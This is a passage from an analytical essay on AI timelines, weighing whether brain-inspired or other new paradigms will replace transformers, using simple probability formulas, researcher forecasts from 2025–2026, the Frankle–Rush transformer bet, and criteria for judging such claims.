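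Expecting a new paradigm can even bring the forecast date forward. If someone gives current methods only a 50% chance of succeeding by 2040 and expects the replacement to be a change on the scale of the transformer (T = 9), the chance of finding that replacement by 2040 is 14/23, or 61%. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.6 then raises F for 2040 from 52% to 57%.

These figures include no delay between the discovery of a new method and its full effect. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that companies now have the computers to do so. A two-year delay would reduce F_shift for 2030 from 20% to 11%.

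The Manifold prediction market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* gives one rough indication of w. It has stood at 44%, which leaves 56% for everything else. But w should be lower than 56%, because a different design might reach AGI first even if transformers would have reached it later.

### The live claims

| Who | Will current methods stall? | Replacement by | From neuroscience? |
|---|---|---|---|
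| Steven Byrnes | Yes | Probably 2030 to 2050 | Yes |
| Yann LeCun | Yes, for language models | 2028 to 2030 | Only loosely |
| Christopher Kanan | Yes, for human-like AI | Mid-2030s | Partly |
| Brad Aimone | Not stated | "Right around the corner" | Yes |
| AAAI survey, 2025 | 76% doubt that scaling suffices | Not asked | Not asked |

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes the most developed case. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that people can found companies and invent sciences, so some learning algorithm can do these things. The same brain design does all of them, though it evolved for life on the savannah, so the algorithm must be general. It also has to fit in the genome, so its core should be fairly simple. Yet neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and simulations based on them have no practical use. He concludes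 that there is a powerful algorithm nobody has found yet, and that finding it will probably take 5 to 25 years.

This is a good argument that such an algorithm exists, but a weaker one about how hard it is to find, since even a simple idea can take a long time to discover. Byrnes himself compared the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. The argument also doesn't show that language models will fall short. Byrnes states that belief without defending it, and explains in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that he withholds his reasons partly because they might help someone build dangerous AI. Readers therefore have only his confidence to go on. His confidence deserves somewhat more weight than Markram's did, because Byrnes hopes that nobody finds the algorithm soon and has no project to promote.

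He also expects little warning, with brain-like AI going from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most two years. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but, in his view, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn without that help, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself, and would then pass human level as easily as it reached it. Byrnes guesses that training one would take about a thousandth of the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used for GPT-4, which a gaming GPU could supply.

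A commenter on Byrnes's essay gives reasons to doubt this speed. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, the commenter points out, but developers still needed years to get from the idea to today's systems. Early versions of a brain-like method would presumably be inefficient too. Companies would run them on huge clusters and combine them with language models, so they would become useful well before they became superhuman. The history of neural networks supports this argument, since backpropagation worked on small problems in 1986 but researchers didn't win the ImageNet contest with it until 2012.

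In a June 2026 update, Byrnes regretted saying that language models would "plateau". He noted that chess programs improve every year and will never take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. The distinction is fair, but it makes his claim compatible with almost any rise in benchmark scores. The best test he has offered is whether AI can plan a company, found it and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

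LeCun's claim is mainly about what a model should learn to predict. A language model predicts the next word. A program that tried to predict every pixel of a video in the same way would waste its effort on details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's alternative first turns the current scene x and the later scene y into short lists of numbers, s(x) and s(y). It then predicts one list from the other and the action a taken in between, and learns by reducing

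‖Pred(s(x), a) − s(y)‖²

The lists can omit whatever is unpredictable. Training must keep the program from giving every scene the same list, which would bring its error to zero. A robot with such a "world model" can predict the results of several actions and choose the best. In 2025 researchers at Meta, where LeCun then worked, trained one on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot data. They used it to make robot arms pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

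In January 2025 LeCun predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model within three to five years, a forecast that can be checked by early 2030. The record of brain-inspired forecasts hardly bears on it, because LeCun's systems learn by backpropagation and contain transformers, even though he often compares AI with animals and children. Alexander reads him as expecting that the first human-level AI may still be a deep learning system. Sam Altman of OpenAI has even less connection to neuroscience. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes his bet that another architecture remains to be found that would be as large an improvement as the transformer was.

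Aimone, who works on neuromorphic computing at Sandia National Laboratories, makes the claim closest to the old forecasts. In a statement that Fellous and colleagues published in January 2026, he wrote that "true brain-inspired algorithms are right around the corner". He argues that so little was known about the brain that researchers could find some support in it for almost any theory of thinking. They now have complete wiring maps of small brains, better recordings and computers large enough to test theories at scale, so they can start to discard the bad ones. This should speed up neuroscience, but it doesn't follow that the surviving theories will make better AI. Aimone gives no date or test, and he says only that the algorithms will help AI, not that they will overtake mainstream machine learning. He would be about as likely to make this statement whether or not such algorithms were close,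 so it is very weak evidence about AI timelines.

In the same collection, Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, predicts the first genuinely human-like AI by the mid-2030s and says it won't be a language model. It would learn continually, simulate outcomes internally instead of "talking to think", and have some form of body. He distinguishes this from AI that does most economically valuable work, which he thinks current methods are approaching. People who disagree about timelines are sometimes forecasting these two separate things. Even if Kanan is right about human-like AI, language models could automate most office work years earlier.

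In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This is real evidence for a stall, but it is weaker than it first appears. Some respondents may have doubted that scaling alone was enough but expected modest changes in training to make up the difference. AI experts as a group also underestimated progress over the following year and a half. And respondents could doubt scaling without expecting neuroscience to help.

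### The forecasts of November 2026

While these researchers were waiting for a new paradigm, several forecasters who follow current methods sharply shortened their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

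Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Measured on a logarithmic scale, AI's share is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed, and even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Since one estimate moved the forecast this far, the next could move it back. Several simpler extrapolations also point to 2027 or 2028, but they rely heavily on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

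The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind is more informative in one respect, because he had been a prominent doubter. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected human-like AI in "the next decade or two". By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

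In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel still maintains that current models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities, but he now expects AI systems that do research to supply those abilities sooner. In terms of the formula, he could keep a high w and still have a short timeline, because F_shift had moved closer to F_current.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress but does not predict a new paradigm. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AI can keep making research more efficient while the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project,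 puts the chance above 50% and expects today's inefficient use of data to "melt away" once AI does the research.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give another reason to expect slower change in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

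These forecasters' timelines differ by a decade or more, and none depends on neuroscience. Rejecting brain-inspired forecasts is therefore no reason to adopt the shortest timelines, because it is also consistent with Erdil's longer one.

### A bet on the transformer

One paradigm-shift claim will soon be tested. In 2022 the computer scientists Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush bet publicly on whether a "Transformer-like model" would still have the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the terms. Frankle bet that it would, and Rush bet that it wouldn't.

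With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks almost certain to win. Transformers still dominate the leading language models, and no rival leads on most language benchmarks. On much the same question, 19 forecasters on Metaculus (2024) have put the chance that transformers will still lead at 98%, and the site plans to resolve it on 2 January. The Manifold market has been as low as 64%. One trader there stopped betting on Rush because they expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better training through reinforcement learning.

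The loose term "Transformer-like" favours Frankle, since a hybrid that kept some attention layers would probably count. This is still a better forecast than most of those about the brain, because it has a date, an outcome and two people on record. It is also a small test of Lindy's Law. The transformer was about five years old when they made the bet, and the bet had four and a half years to run, so Rush's chance of winning under the rule was 4.5/9.5, or 47%. Rush will almost certainly lose. One loss at those odds doesn't refute the rule, but it gives no reason to think that the rule underestimates the chances of new paradigms.

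### Objections

Neural networks won after decades of dismissal, and most of the sceptics on record were wrong, which is a good reason not to give any brain-inspired programme a zero chance. But experts dismiss most ideas that later fail as well as some that later succeed, so dismissal also has a likelihood ratio near 1. Brain simulation and cortical algorithms faced strong criticism too, and the critics have been right so far. The precedent is also a poor basis for predicting a near date, since neural networks took 54 years to win.

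A better objection is that neuroscientists now have far richer data than any earlier forecaster did, so the old failures may be a poor guide. Aimone hopes that complete wiring maps could rule out theories that have survived for decades. If the new data doubled the chance that a replacement would come from neuroscience, from 20% to 40%, the probability of the example claim would rise from 4% to 8%. The timeline would change only if the data also made the replacement arrive sooner. Neuroscientists may also need a broad outline of how the cortex works more than they need further detail. Byrnes thinks that the 100,000 or so existing papers on the brain would become very useful once someone had that outline, which suggests that it is the harder part to get.

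The most serious objection is that every forecast on the scorecard assumed human researchers, and AI systems may find a new paradigm much sooner. Patel argues that AI research suits these systems well because companies care whether a method works and seldom need a theory of why, so a system can try many combinations and keep the best. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already available.

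If AI speeds up the search by a factor s, then t years of work count as st years, and F_shift becomes st/(T + st). The next table keeps T = 16 and the earlier 70% chance that current methods will succeed by 2030 if they suffice.

| Speed of the search | New paradigm by 2030 | F for 2030 with w = 0.2 | F for 2030 with w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 1.7 times | 30% | 62% | 46% |
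| 10 times | 71% | 70% | 71% |

If research went ten times faster, the need for a new paradigm would no longer affect the date much, but at 1.7 times, the factor estimated for Anthropic, it still matters a good deal. Even 1.7 may be too high for the search for a new paradigm, since according to Patel, METR's finding concerns well-scoped tasks, and this search is not one. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's judgement that there is very little evidence yet that AI can ask powerful questions in mathematics or find profound new fields. If Erdil is right about computing power, AI researchers would also have to wait for machines to test their ideas on.

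Byrnes rejects the objection altogether. He expects language models to remain research tools, like programming software and search engines. That was easier to believe in June 2025 than after the 2026 results in mathematics. The objection is strong enough that people who expect a new paradigm should no longer infer a long timeline from that expectation. But it adds little to the case for neuroscience, since there is no particular reason for an AI that searches millions of designs to start with the brain.

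### What would make a new claim stronger

A new claim that brain-inspired AI will overtake the mainstream deserves more weight than the base rate gives it if it comes with evidence that the failed ones lacked:

- **A date and a named test.** The Rush–Frankle wager is a good model. The test should be one on which mainstream systems are also trying to win, because a record on a neglected benchmark proves little.
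- **Results on problems the developers haven't seen,** run by someone with no stake in the outcome.
- **An ablation,** which removes the brain-like feature and measures what is lost. In 2012 Krizhevsky's team reported that taking out any one of the middle layers of their network cost about two percentage points of accuracy, so depth was doing real work. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model failed a test of this kind.
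- **A fair comparison,** with a well-tuned mainstream system given the same data and computing power. For a claim about energy, that means measured energy, including memory.
- **Gains that grow with computing power.** This is the best sign that a method which is behind today could lead later.

The last of these needs only a few training runs at different sizes. Suppose a mainstream method has an error rate of 20% that falls by a tenth with every tenfold increase in computing power, and a new method has an error rate of 40% that falls by three-tenths:

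| Computing power | Mainstream error | New method's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| 100 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| 1,000 | 14.6% | 13.7% |

The new method looks far behind in the first row but wins in the last. A forecast based on such trends would still be uncertain, because they can change, but it would rest on measurements. Researchers at OpenAI published a real comparison of this kind in 2020, in which transformers made better use of long texts than the older recurrent networks and pulled ahead as models grew. The forward-forward algorithm has done the opposite, falling further behind backpropagation on harder tasks and in deeper networks.

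Byrnes would object that such evidence will come too late, because he expects the decisive algorithm to look like a minor research topic until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. If so, the lack of promising results today is only weak evidence against him. His advice to prepare early for brain-like AI may still be sound, since preparing can be worthwhile even for an unlikely event. But if he expects no early evidence, none can support his forecast either, so for now its probability has to rest on the argument for it and the record of similar claims.
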